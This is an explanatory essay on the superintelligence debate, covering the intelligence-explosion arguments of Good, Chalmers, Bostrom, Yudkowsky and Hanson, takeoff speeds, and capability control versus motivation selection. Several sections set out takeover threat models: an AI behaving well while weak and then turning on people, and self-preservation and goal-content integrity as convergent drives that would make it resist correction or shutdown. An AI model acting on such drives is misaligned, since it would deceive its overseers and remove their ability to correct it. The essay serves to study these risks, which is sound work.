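# AI capability control and the technological singularity in the debate over superintelligence and existential risk

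## What the two ideas mean and how they became linked

The technological singularity is a hypothesised point at which technological change, driven by machine intelligence, moves beyond human control or prediction. AI capability control is the effort to prevent harm from an AI system by restricting what it can do, regardless of its goals. The two ideas are discussed together because a singularity would produce the kind of machine that people would most need to restrict and would find hardest to restrict.

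Both ideas concern superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines as an intellect that greatly exceeds human performance in virtually all domains of interest. A program that beats every chess grandmaster but can do nothing else is not a superintelligence, because its ability is too narrow. The definition does not require consciousness or any particular kind of goal. Some writers set a higher bar. In *The Singularity*, a philosophical analysis of the whole argument, Chalmers (2010) reserves the word for an AI at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse.

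The debate is usually about existential risk, also Bostrom's term, which means a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A world in which people live on as well-kept dependants, with no say over anything important, would arguably count. Yudkowsky reported in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) that Bostrom, in his catalogue of such risks, ranked badly programmed superintelligence fourth among eleven ways in which intelligent life might suddenly die out.

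That book-length document, by Yudkowsky, the founder of what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), also set out the idea of friendly AI, an advanced AI whose goals are good for humanity and stay that way. A short introduction from the same year, KurzweilAI's *What is Friendly AI?* (2001), defines it more simply as an AI whose actions are on the whole beneficial to people. This definition leaves out the hard part, which is keeping the goals good. Yudkowsky wanted them to survive while the system rebuilt its own mind, perhaps many times, far past the human level.

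Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) named the two families into which most proposed remedies fall, capability control and motivation selection. Capability control methods try to prevent bad outcomes by restricting what an AI can do, according to a reference entry on the EA Forum, a discussion site of the effective altruism movement. A companion entry, *Motivation selection method*, covers attempts to influence what an AI wants to do. Keeping a system off the internet or fitting it with an off switch is capability control, while training it to care about the people it works for is motivation selection. The two sometimes overlap, since an off switch works only as long as the system lets people press it, which depends partly on what the system wants.

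### Three things called "the singularity"

In mathematics, a singularity is a point at which a quantity stops being finite or well behaved. The word's application to history goes back at least to the mathematician John von Neumann. In 1958, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled a conversation with him about ever faster progress, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race". Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, quotes this recollection and adds that von Neumann apparently had ordinary technical progress in mind, not superhuman minds. The word has since covered at least three different claims, which Yudkowsky distinguished in a post for MIRI (2007).

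Accelerating change is the idea, associated with the inventor Ray Kurzweil, that technological change speeds up because technology helps to make more technology. On this view, people who judge the future by their own past will expect too little change. The strong form adds that progress follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so forecasters can estimate when a given technology will arrive. Kurzweil used this method in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005) to predict human-level AI around 2030.

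The idea of a prediction horizon comes from Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer. He thought writers of careful technological fiction had been the first to run into it, as "an opaque wall across the future". Human forecasts rest on models of a world in which humans are the most intelligent beings, and those models would no longer apply if something more intelligent were in charge. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Deep Blue, the IBM chess computer. To predict its moves, you would have to play at its level. The strong form of the idea, that nothing can be predicted after such a change, seems overstated, since a weak player who cannot predict any of a champion's moves can still predict who will win.

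The idea of an intelligence explosion, in which AI designs better AI, which designs better AI again, at a rising pace, comes from the British statistician I. J. Good. The feedback loop behind it is recursive self-improvement, in which a system either rewrites itself or builds a successor. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) describes the singularity as the end state, the intelligence explosion as the process that leads there, and recursive self-improvement as the mechanism.

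Yudkowsky's strong form of this claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. If the average were 0.9, a first improvement would lead to about ten in all (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 and so on) before the process stopped. At 1.1, the process would keep growing until it met some physical limit.

Chalmers describes a fourth sense, stricter and almost literal. Suppose that computing speed doubles every two years of its designers' working time, and that the designers are themselves programs running on those computers. The first doubling takes two years. The designers now work twice as fast, so the next takes one year, and the one after that six months. Infinitely many doublings would therefore take place within 2 + 1 + ½ + ¼ + … = 4 years. Chalmers says this is physically impossible, but that the process could still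 go a very long way before it stops. He also notes that a mind can get faster without becoming more intelligent, so a "speed explosion" and an intelligence explosion are separate events, though they combine well.

Yudkowsky's three claims support one another in their modest forms but conflict in their strong forms. Extending today's curve of computing progress to 2099, for example, means denying both that the world after superhuman AI is unpredictable and that progress will then rise faster than the curve. People blur the claims anyway. Vinge called the intellectual runaway, which is Good's idea, "the essence of the Singularity". In *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues treat "the Singularity" as just a later name for Good's explosion. When Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, announced in July 2026 that the singularity was under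 way, he described it as one exponential curve with no decisive tipping point, which sounds much more like Kurzweil than Good.

The meaning of "singularity" matters for the question of control. Smooth acceleration gives people dates to prepare for. If the singularity is a complete horizon, nothing beyond it can be foreseen, including the danger, so this meaning could hardly support a warning. Only Good's intelligence explosion accounts for where a machine's advantage over people would come from and why they might have little time to react. From here on, "singularity" means an intelligence explosion unless otherwise stated.

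### Good's proviso

The worry about controlling AI is older than the idea of an intelligence explosion. Alan Turing warned in 1951 that a thinking machine might think better than people do. *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?* (Wilks, 2019) quotes the passage, in which Turing mentioned keeping such machines subservient "by turning off the power at strategic moments". He did not claim this would work, and said that even if it did, humans should feel greatly humbled as a species.

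Good, who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any person, however clever. Because designing machines is one of those activities, he argued, an ultraintelligent machine could design still better machines. There would then "unquestionably" be an intelligence explosion, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The first such machine would be the last invention people ever need to make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

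That proviso covers both of Bostrom's families, since docility concerns the machine's motives and keeping it under control concerns what it can do. Good also made control depend on docility, because in his version the machine tells people how to control it. This is somewhat circular, since a machine that is not docile has no reason to give honest advice on how to restrain it, while one that is reliably docile needs much less restraint. In a lecture for IBM six years earlier, Good had relied on motives alone, saying that the important thing would be to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

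Good opened his 1965 paper by stating that human survival depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine. He valued the machine at a "megakeynes", a million times the worth to the world of the economist John Maynard Keynes, and cited an estimate that put Keynes's worth at no less than 100,000 million pounds. He conceded that the machine's value could be negative, since humanity might become redundant. He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the machine by the end of the twentieth century.

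Good also answered two objections. B. V. Bowden had said on British television that building a machine only as clever as a person would be pointless, because people already have an easier way of producing human brains. Good replied that anyone who could build such a machine could probably build an ultraintelligent one for double the cost. The other objection came from a science-fiction story in which a machine refuses to design a better one for fear of losing its job. Good answered that such a machine could gradually improve itself instead. The second reply is adequate, but the first is a guess, because Good gave no argument for the factor of two. Much of the later dispute over the intelligence explosion concerns that gap between matching people and far surpassing them.

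Later writers paid more attention to the explosion than to the proviso. James Barrat, who wrote a popular book on the dangers of AI, complained in Gizmodo that quotations of the famous paragraph usually omit its last clause. Chalmers's paper, for example, ends its quotation just before that clause.

### From Vinge to Bostrom

Vinge quoted Good's proviso in full but found it too reassuring. He wrote that Good had captured the essence of the runaway but had not pursued "its most disturbing consequences". Vinge argued that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. In the paper, written for a NASA symposium, he said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

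He then considered possible remedies and doubted each of them. He argued that a ban would fail because every advance in automation brings an economic, military or even artistic advantage, so forbidding such advances only ensures that someone else gets them first. The engineer Eric Drexler had suggested physically confining superhuman machines, or binding them with rules, so that people could examine and use their results safely. Vinge thought confinement impractical against a mind much faster than its keepers. He expected that rules strict enough to be safe would make a machine less able, and that competition would then favour machines without them. The main remedies in the present debate, and a standard objection to each, were thus already in print in 1993. Vinge placed what hope he had in setting good initial conditions, and in using computers to amplify human intelligence so that people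 themselves might become the superhuman minds.

Yudkowsky shared the doubts about restraint and turned them into a design rule. *Creating Friendly AI* excludes any solution that relies on the AI having limited intelligence or false beliefs, on the grounds that it might work in the short term but would fail utterly in the long term. The document also assumes that nobody can constrain the AI by force. The reasoning resembles planning for a toll bridge, where a cautious revenue forecaster assumes half the expected traffic, while a cautious engineer assumes ten times the traffic, most of it heavy trucks. Similarly, a cautious forecaster of AI assumes that the climb past human level will take months or years and that somebody can always pull the plug, while a cautious designer plans for a climb of weeks or hours and assumes that nobody will be able to shut the AI down.

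A rule about what to design for is not evidence of what will happen, although Yudkowsky did also believe that the very fast scenario was the most likely. He dismissed the remaining option, giving up the technology, as "implausible to the point of impossibility" because he expected computing power to keep growing until states and factions that ignored the ban, and eventually a lone hacker, could build AI. By 2025 he had reversed himself and was arguing, in a book with Nate Soares, that nobody should build superintelligence.

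Chalmers brought the subject into academic philosophy and divided the safeguards into internal constraints, which concern how people build the AI, and external constraints, which concern its relations with the rest of the world. Bostrom later drew a similar but not identical division. Chalmers's internal constraints include both giving an AI carefully chosen values and designing it to lack certain abilities, whereas Bostrom would count the missing abilities as capability control.

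In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom called all this the control problem. A reading guide to the book, *Superintelligence 13*, explains it as a new version of the old problem of getting an employee to do what the employer wants, with the developer as employer and the AI as employee. Employers can watch how their staff behave, but developers cannot rely on this because an AI with bad goals would have reason to behave well while it was weak. Developers can instead limit the system (by confinement, incentives, stunted abilities or tripwires) or shape its motives. According to John Danaher's summary for the IEET, a technology-ethics institute, Bostrom insisted that either kind of method be in place before the AI reaches superintelligence, since afterwards it might hold a decisive advantage over everyone. Bostrom gave shaping motives the larger role and treated capability control as a supplement.

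### The chain of argument

Put together, the argument that joins the singularity to capability control runs like this:

1. AI becomes as good as its designers at designing AI.
2. Improvement then feeds on itself, at a rising pace.
3. The result outclasses people in virtually every domain.
4. Its goals may conflict with theirs.
5. People must therefore restrict it, give it safe goals or not build it.

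A system's goals can conflict with ours without malice. Chalmers describes a system that values scientific progress and is neutral about human existence, and says we could not expect humans to survive alongside it in the long run. Someone who agrees with Kant that a fully rational being is also moral could reject the argument at this step, because an intelligence explosion might then bring a morality explosion too. Chalmers takes this view seriously but leans towards Hume's view that a mind can have any goals, however rational it is.

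People who think an intelligence explosion is likely accept the chain of reasoning as far as superintelligence, but they can hold any view on how to respond. Disagreements over the remedy are mostly about the last two steps. Advocates of safe goals say that good design can prevent the conflict, and many of them doubt that restrictions would hold against an AI smarter than the people imposing them. Advocates of limits doubt that anyone will be able to verify an AI's goals in time, so they want protection that does not depend on them. Others would not build superintelligence yet because they think neither remedy is ready. Their critics reply, much as Vinge did, that somebody else would build it.

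Sceptics of the singularity hypothesis reject a much earlier step in the argument. Some doubt that AI will match its designers across the whole of their work. More often, they expect each improvement to be harder to find than the last, so that the feedback loop slows down instead of speeding up. If they are right, the danger would develop much less suddenly, and people would have more time to notice and correct mistakes. Control could still be a problem, because researchers could build a superintelligence through decades of ordinary work, without an intelligence explosion, and its goals could conflict with theirs.

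## The case for an intelligence explosion

Good argued for an intelligence explosion in a few sentences and called the result unquestionable, but many people have since disputed it. Asterisk's *More Was Possible*, a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, calls it probably the most controversial premise even among people who seriously worry about superintelligence. Its best-known defences address different questions. Chalmers asks whether superintelligence would follow from human-level AI at all, and Bostrom asks how quickly it would follow. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, asks what we would need to know to answer these questions.

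### From human-level AI to superintelligence

Chalmers works with three levels of machine. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average person, "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent person, and "AI++" is superintelligence in his demanding sense. His argument has three premises:

1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.

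Each premise includes the condition "absent defeaters", meaning unless something stops people or machines from using their abilities. "Before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades, so his claim is much weaker than Good's or Vinge's. Writing in 2010, he said he would be surprised to see human-level AI within three decades, though he put the chance of it before 2100 at over one half.

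Chalmers supports the first premise with two arguments. First, the brain appears to be a machine, like every other organ, so people should eventually be able to emulate it, simulating its workings closely enough to reproduce roughly how its owner behaves. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so engineers, who have foresight, should be able to produce it much faster. Philosophers such as John Searle and Ned Block have argued that an emulation might behave like a person and still have no mind. Chalmers avoids this objection by defining intelligence in terms of behaviour, since a machine that acts superintelligently will transform the world whether or not it understands anything. Another objection is that something nonphysical drives human behaviour and no machine can reproduce it. He sees little evidence for this but does not rule it out.

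The second premise depends on how people first create AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if people can easily improve it and so get more intelligent systems. He points out that sex is not extendible, because better sex does not produce more intelligent children. Emulation is not clearly extendible either, since a more faithful copy of a brain need not be more intelligent. But programmers can nearly always improve a program or a learning algorithm. Anyone who rejects the premise has to think that human intelligence is near some upper limit, or that our ability to build minds runs out at exactly our own level. Either would be quite a coincidence. Bowden saw no point in building a machine merely as clever as a person, and this argument is a better reply to him than Good's guess about doubling the cost.

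The third premise is Good's idea, which Chalmers sets out as a mathematical induction. The first AI+ is AI₁, its creator is AI₀, and the gap in intelligence between them is δ. If AI₁ is sufficiently better than AI₀ at designing minds, it can build an AI₂ at least δ more intelligent than itself. AI₂ can then build AI₃, and so on until the gaps add up to superintelligence. Most of this is true by definition or by logic. The exception is an empirical claim that could be false, which Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis. The thesis is that increases in intelligence always lead to proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems.

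The outcome of repeated self-improvement depends on how the gains change from one generation to the next. If every generation is 10 per cent more intelligent than the last, the 49th is more than a hundred times as intelligent as the starting point. But if the first gain is 10 per cent and each later gain is half the previous one, the machines never get more than about 21 per cent above the starting point, even if they improve themselves forever.

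Chalmers accepts that diminishing returns of this kind are perhaps the most serious obstacle to the loop. He replies that even among people, small differences in design ability seem to have large effects: Alan Turing gave us the computer, while an average person designs nothing important. This reply seems logically weak to me, because the loop requires design ability to produce greater design ability, and Turing's talent produced a computer rather than a more talented designer.

 

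Chalmers's fallback argument is stronger. The proportionality thesis needs to hold only for one kind of system over enough generations, not for every possible mind or without limit. A modest rise in intelligence combined with a large rise in speed would also have some of the same effects. Thorstad (2022) argues in *Against the singularity hypothesis* that neither Chalmers nor Bostrom has justified his growth assumptions. In his 2012 reply to 26 commentaries on his paper, Chalmers expressed mild disappointment that none had concentrated on the proportionality thesis.

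The argument also depends on what "10 per cent more intelligent" means. Chalmers admits that if it works on one scale of intelligence, it will almost certainly fail on another, such as a logarithmic one. He therefore restates it without the term "intelligence". He supposes that there is an ability G, which might be programming, and that having more of it makes a system proportionately better at creating systems with G. He also supposes that a large enough rise in G always brings some rise in H, another ability that people care about, such as scientific reasoning. If we can build a machine with more G than we have, G explodes and H rises with it. Whether H does rise with G is an empirical question, and Chalmers thinks the link is more plausible for doing science than for being happy. The answer also affects how dangerous an explosion would be, because a system that became superhuman at programming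 but stayed mediocre at strategy and persuasion would be much less of a threat.

Some of the defeaters that could prevent an explosion are situational, such as a nuclear war or a shortage of energy. Others are motivational: people might decide against building AI+, governments might prevent it, or an AI+ might see no advantage in creating its own successor. Chalmers considers the motivational ones the most likely. He thinks a single AI+ with a strong desire to build better ones would be enough for an explosion only if it came first, since other AI+ systems might otherwise hold it back. When he raised the subject at West Point, the US military academy, the cadets and staff agreed that their government would not try to prevent AI+, for fear that a foreign power would build it first. Given these possible defeaters, he claims only a prima facie case that several important abilities would explode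 if nothing stopped them.

### How fast it would go

Planning for an intelligence explosion requires a more precise timescale than "within decades". Bostrom defines the takeoff as the period between a machine reaching the intelligence of an ordinary adult and far exceeding that of all humanity combined. A slow takeoff lasts decades or centuries, which gives people time to test approaches one after another, train experts and negotiate treaties. A moderate takeoff lasts months or years, which is enough time to use existing institutions but not to create new ones. A fast takeoff lasts minutes, hours or days, so the outcome depends on preparations people have already made.

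To estimate which is likeliest, Bostrom writes the speed of improvement as a ratio:

Rate of change in intelligence = optimisation power / recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled design effort going into the system, and recalcitrance is how strongly the system resists improvement. Katja Grace, who ran an online reading group on the book, notes in *Superintelligence 6* that the equation is true by definition. It cannot be used to predict anything without assumptions about how its two terms will behave.

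Bostrom expects the effort that goes into improving the system to rise in two stages. In the first, nearly all of it comes from people, and it grows because a machine that has just matched a human attracts money, researchers and computers. The second begins at what he calls the crossover, when the system contributes more to its own improvement than everyone else does. From then on, any gain in the system's ability also increases the effort going into its next improvement. If recalcitrance stays constant, its ability grows exponentially.

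Bostrom illustrates how fast an intelligence explosion could be with an example in which steady human effort has been doubling a system's ability every 18 months. Constant effort can produce that pattern only if recalcitrance, the difficulty of improving the system, falls as ability rises. If it keeps falling in the same way after the crossover, when the system itself starts to drive most of its improvement, the next doubling takes 7.5 months, and the system is a thousand times as capable within 17.9 months. The equation gives infinite ability at month 18, which is a good reason not to take it literally, and Bostrom offers it only as an illustration.

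Recalcitrance could be low if AI lacks only one key idea, because the system might then jump from well below human level to well above it when somebody finds that idea. It could also be low if the machine still has a lot to read. Bostrom imagines one that understands text as well as a ten-year-old but reads at computer speed, and so masters the Library of Congress within weeks. The machine's owners might also buy more computers. A program that first runs on a personal computer could have thousands of times the hardware for a million dollars. Bostrom calls such unused resources an overhang.

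He also borrows a point from Yudkowsky, who thinks people misjudge the scale of intelligence because they picture the village idiot and Einstein at opposite ends of it. Within the range of all possible minds, the two are very close together. AI might therefore look stupid for a long time and then pass through the entire human range in a month or so. But as Grace observes, this explains how we might mistake low recalcitrance for high without giving any reason to think that recalcitrance is low.

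She is also unconvinced by the overhangs. She argues that a machine able to read would surely have read most of the internet while learning to, and that developers would already have bought extra hardware if it were cheap and useful. Her first point has held for language models, which developers train on vast quantities of text from the beginning. Much of Bostrom's case for a sudden fall in recalcitrance thus depends on assuming that AI arrives fully formed, with all the easy gains still to be made.

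Grace breaks the argument into ten steps. She finds the fifth the most disputed, which is that either progress before the crossover will itself be explosive or the crossover is close. In her example, Google makes its search engine 10 per cent faster, and its staff spend about half a per cent of their working time searching. The improvement saves them 0.05 per cent of their time, so the next improvement comes only 1.0005 times as fast. To reach the crossover, Google's products would have to do most of the company's work. Grace also used renewable energy to test whether more effort reliably produces more progress. Public funding had risen steeply around 1980, yet she found surprisingly little relation between funding and the performance of the technologies. This is a single case, and solar panels do not design their successors as AI might, but it does count against assuming that a surge in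 AI funding would produce a proportionate surge in progress.

The modern form of the question no longer involves a hardware overhang. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* is about whether better software alone could keep the loop of AI improving AI accelerating on a fixed stock of computers.

Bostrom concedes that no change on this scale has ever happened in hours or days, so the historical base rate for a fast takeoff is zero. He also says that nobody knows the shape of the recalcitrance curve, and that the first machine to match people might come from a large project using expensive supercomputers that its owners could not cheaply multiply. So far, AI has developed much more through large, expensive projects than through clever programs on cheap computers. Bostrom does not rule out a slow takeoff, but he still considers a fast or moderate one more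 likely.

### One project or many

The speed of a takeoff also affects how many projects are near the front when it ends. Bostrom says a project has a decisive strategic advantage if its lead in technology and other resources is large enough to let it dominate the world completely. It might then form a singleton, his word for a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could be a tyranny, a democracy, or the AI itself.

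Nick Bostrom looks at six twentieth-century technology races, including those for the fission bomb, the satellite and the intercontinental missile, in which the runner-up was between one month and five years behind the leader. A takeoff lasting days would be shorter than almost any of these gaps, so the first project would finish before the second began. If the takeoff lasted decades, several projects would go through it at the same time.

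A moderate takeoff could leave one project far ahead or several close together, and its acceleration matters as much as its total length. Suppose that a project takes nine months to get from human level to the crossover and another three to reach superintelligence, and that the leading project is six months ahead of its rival. For half a year both are in the middle of their takeoffs and seem to be in a race. But the leader reaches superintelligence in month 12, and its rival only reaches the crossover in month 15.

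Whoever holds a decisive strategic advantage might not use it. The United States was the only nuclear power from 1945 to 1949 and did not conquer the world. Bostrom thinks an AI might have fewer reasons to hold back, because it would have no internal factions and might not share the human dislike of large gambles. This part of the case rests on what kinds of mind are possible and gives little evidence about which kind people will build. *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage* (Kokotajlo, 2019) used historical analogies to argue that even a gradual takeoff could put one project in command. Kokotajlo later added a note saying that the original argument contained a big mistake.

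Someone planning restrictions on AI would need to know whether to expect one project to pull far ahead or many to remain at similar levels. In the first case, the outcome depends almost entirely on how well the leading project controls its system. If many projects are at similar levels, good restrictions at the best-run laboratory would not constrain the others.

### Returns on thinking

Yudkowsky calls the underlying quantity the return on cognitive reinvestment, meaning how much additional thinking a mind gets back when it spends its thinking on making itself faster, larger or better designed. He illustrates this with the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team started in Chicago in December 1942. Each neutron led on average to 1.0006 new ones, and the reaction doubled every two minutes until the team shut it down. It was that slow only because about 0.6 per cent of the neutrons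 emerged after a delay. If the prompt neutrons, which emerge immediately, had alone produced the same multiplication factor, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

How fast an AI improves itself depends on both the return on each round of improvement and the generation time, which is how long each round takes. An AI that has to wait for new chip factories resembles Fermi's reactor, while one that can benefit at once from rewriting its own software resembles the version without the delay. Yudkowsky does not offer the comparison as an argument, since uranium is not intelligent. He notes that the AI case is harder because a rational agent, unlike uranium, will generally try to get around an obstacle.

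He then describes three possible worlds. In the "intelligence fizzle", each further gain requires exponentially more computing than the last, as with many problems in computer science, so a million copies of von Neumann achieve only slightly more than one. In the "intelligence combustion", AI speeds up the world economy gradually, because the economy is already full of clever agents reinvesting their discoveries and has grown roughly exponentially as a result. In the "intelligence explosion", a single system gets large returns quickly and overtakes everyone else.

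Yudkowsky believes in the third and gives two main reasons. The first is that evolution did not need exponentially more time for each step from early hominids to modern humans, which suggests that intelligence does not become drastically harder to increase. The second is that people made all their gains from farming, science and computers without being able to use the proceeds to enlarge their brains or speed up their neurons, while an AI could do the equivalent. The first reason is shaky, because what was hard for natural selection may be easy for engineers and vice versa, and he calls his own short version incredibly oversimplified. The second is much better, because economic history records growth with the human brain held fixed and so may be a poor guide to growth once that changes.

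Still, having a better reason to doubt the old curve does not let us predict a new one. Yudkowsky says that we have no strong grasp of how hard it is to improve a general AI, and that nobody should expect to predict the critical moment as Fermi did for the first nuclear reactor. He presents the size of the returns as an open problem.

### Hanson's reply

Yudkowsky attributes the combustion view, roughly, to the economist Robin Hanson, though Hanson had not confirmed the description. The two had argued about it in a long series of blog posts in 2008 and again in person in 2011. Their exchanges later became an ebook, *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, which runs to 730 pages according to Haggstrom (2013). "Foom" is their name for an AI improving its own abilities very quickly.

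Hanson expected an AI revolution to resemble the agricultural and industrial ones. The blog essay *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* illustrates his view with mechanical gears, which led to the steam engine and then the railway, with different people contributing at each stage. Hanson thinks intelligence works the same way, because it is our name for being good at many mental tasks, which takes many separate skills or modules. Brundage's review of Bostrom's book quotes his conclusion that "there's no one place to improve it". In his view, thousands of teams improve the modules a little at a time and sell the results to one another.

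A project that wanted to overtake the world would have to innovate faster than everyone else combined. It would lose income if it kept its discoveries secret, but selling them would help its competitors improve too. Hanson compares people who expect one project to succeed at this to someone in the year 1000 who hears that "industry" is coming and will involve iron and coal, and who pictures a blacksmith forging himself an industry. He has also asked why other tools that help to make better tools never set off an explosion. The computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart proposed such a self-improving set of software tools, and it did not take over the world. In *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), Hanson still argued that advances rarely come in very large jumps and that one project rarely keeps a powerful technology to itself for long.

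Hanson has nonetheless predicted that once people can copy human minds onto computers, the world economy will double in somewhere between a month and a year, instead of about fifteen years as it does now. He accepts that feedback loops exist, and that brain emulation could bring a sudden jump because an emulation that almost works is nearly useless. But he denies that the gains would be concentrated in one place.

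His reply therefore seriously challenges the idea of a decisive strategic advantage but hardly affects Chalmers's argument, whose three premises are compatible with an explosion spread across ten thousand firms. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) defends a similarly broad claim, that AI able to speed up research could produce a century of technological progress in a few years. Such a period could be extremely dangerous even if no single system took over.

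Events since 2008 have gone somewhat against both men's views. Yudkowsky has acknowledged that deep learning, the training of large neural networks, advanced much faster and earlier than the view he had defended against Hanson implied. Hanson wrote in 2014 that software might take centuries to rival human abilities, which now looks much too slow. His claim that there is no single place to improve intelligence also looks doubtful, now that one training method has raised performance on a huge range of tasks at once. But this progress has taken enormous amounts of hardware and the work of many competing teams, much as Hanson would have expected, and no developer has yet moved far ahead of all the others.

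The remaining disagreement is largely about how fast improvements spread. If what an AI learns about improving AI soon reaches its competitors, through sale, imitation or publication, they all benefit from the feedback, and Hanson is right that progress would be spread across many systems. If most of the benefit stays with the system that made the discovery, even a short lead could widen very quickly. The history of software supports Hanson's view. Yudkowsky replies that no past software could redesign the intelligence that designed it.

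## The case for giving AI safe goals

Superintelligence might come from one system that outruns everyone else, as Yudkowsky expects, or from thousands of competing teams, as Hanson expects. In either case, the outcome would depend heavily on the machines' goals. Friendly AI theorists treat restrictions as a stopgap, because they expect a more intelligent system to find a way round them. They see goals as the lasting problem, because good goals would keep working as a system became more intelligent and better at achieving them. In *Ethical issues in advanced artificial intelligence*, Bostrom (2006) therefore wanted designers to give a superintelligence human-friendly motives from the start.

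Bad goals would last just as well as good ones, so designers may get only one chance. In *Giving AIs safe motivations*, Carlsmith (2025) says they would have to build an AI that does not go rogue even where going rogue would succeed. This is hard to test because developers can safely observe an AI only in situations where misbehaviour would fail. They then have to hope that it also behaves well in situations where misbehaviour would succeed.

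### Any goal, at any level of intelligence

Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, argues that we cannot count on a sufficiently intelligent machine to work out for itself that it ought to be kind. His orthogonality thesis is that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, meaning a goal that an agent pursues for its own sake. A superintelligence might care only about counting the grains of sand on the Philippine island of Boracay. Bostrom allows for a few exceptions, such as that a very simple mind could not hold a very complicated goal, and that a mind that urgently wanted to be stupid would not stay intelligent for long.

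The thesis fits well with Hume's view that beliefs alone never motivate anyone, but Bostrom does not rely on that view. He defines intelligence as skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. He borrows the philosopher Derek Parfit's example of an imaginary man who cares about his future pains in the normal way, except for those that will fall on a Tuesday. The man may well be irrational, but he could still be a superb planner. Likewise, even if there are moral facts that move anyone who fully grasps them, a machine could be brilliant at planning and still fail to grasp them.

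Defining intelligence so narrowly makes the thesis easy to defend, but it also means the thesis can only show which minds are possible, not which ones people will build. Bostrom does guess that a machine devoted to calculating the decimals of pi would probably be easier to build than one with human values. Language models have not supported this guess so far. They pick up many human attitudes from the human writing they learn from, and a highly capable system whose only goal is to calculate pi still looks like a much stranger thing to build.

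### Why different goals lead to similar plans

The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that some of a machine's behavior can be predicted even if its goal could be almost anything. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2007), a paper for a conference held the following year, he identified several "drives" that sufficiently advanced systems of any design would have "unless explicitly counteracted". His standard example is a robot with the harmless-sounding goal of playing chess. The robot could play better with more computing power, and it could use money to buy chess books and hire tutors. *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) extends this reasoning to breaking into computers and robbing banks.

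Bostrom's version is the instrumental convergence thesis. Some things would help an agent to achieve a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He lists five:

- self-preservation, since an agent that still exists can go on working towards its goal
- goal-content integrity, or keeping its present final goals, since an agent that stops wanting something will probably stop bringing it about
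- cognitive enhancement
- better technology
- more resources

Each of these goals has exceptions. An agent might change its own goals so that others could trust its promises. More intelligence is not always worth the resources it takes. A sea squirt larva, for example, digests part of its own brain after attaching itself permanently to a rock. An agent has less reason to acquire resources if it has capable rivals or lacks the technology to expand easily. A superintelligence without serious competitors has the most reason to do so, because it could send out a single self-copying space probe whose descendants would gather material from one galaxy after another. Even an AI that cared only about its home planet could use the extra matter to build defences around it.

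Together, the two theses suggest how a superintelligence without malice could pose an existential risk, though neither is very alarming alone. Orthogonality means that we cannot assume a superintelligence will share our values. Convergence means that even an AI with a harmless goal might do harm, because people use resources that it could use and might try to stop it. Superintelligence would give it the means to win such a conflict. Bostrom imagines an AI whose goal is to calculate decimals of pi. It cooperates with people while that gets it more decimals, but turns against them once it expects to get more by destroying humanity. Such an AI would also have a reason to prevent anyone from correcting its goals, so a mistake made at the start could be permanent.

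The argument shows that a superintelligence with badly chosen goals would be dangerous, but not how likely developers are to choose bad goals or fail to instil the ones they chose.

### The machine that had to prove the Riemann hypothesis

An old illustration of the same point uses a mathematical problem. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed what is now called the Riemann hypothesis, which implies a very tight limit on how far the number of primes below any given number can differ from a standard estimate. Alignment Forum's *Riemann Hypothesis Catastrophe* describes an AI whose operators ask it to prove the hypothesis. The AI converts all the matter in the solar system into computing hardware, killing all humans in the process. In milder versions it converts only the Earth. The idea may come from the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, and Yudkowsky discussed it in *Creating Friendly AI*.

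On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced that he and Claude, the company's language model, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. The proof is about 17 million lines of computer-checkable code. *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (MoveTheNeedle.news, 2026) reports that two organisations that maintain the proof-checking software and its mathematical library endorsed it the next day. No readable version exists. Romero (2026), in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything*, reports that Alpöge's attempt to produce one ran to more than 250,000 pages. The proof was produced without the disaster imagined in the thought experiment, in which an AI given this problem turns the solar system into computing hardware.

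The proof spoils the illustration as a story. Whoever invented it chose the Riemann hypothesis because it seemed hard enough to need a planet's worth of computing, but the proof needed far less. The proof also shows that a system can contribute to mathematics this difficult without treating everything else in the world as raw material, which counts against any claim that great ability alone makes a machine ruthless.

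Bostrom and Omohundro's argument, however, is about an agent that has the proof as its overriding goal, makes its own long-term plans and is powerful enough to take what it needs. Alpöge guided the search himself, starting from a simpler mathematical setting, and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Claude could not have seized the Earth, so the fact that it didn't is very weak evidence about a system that could.

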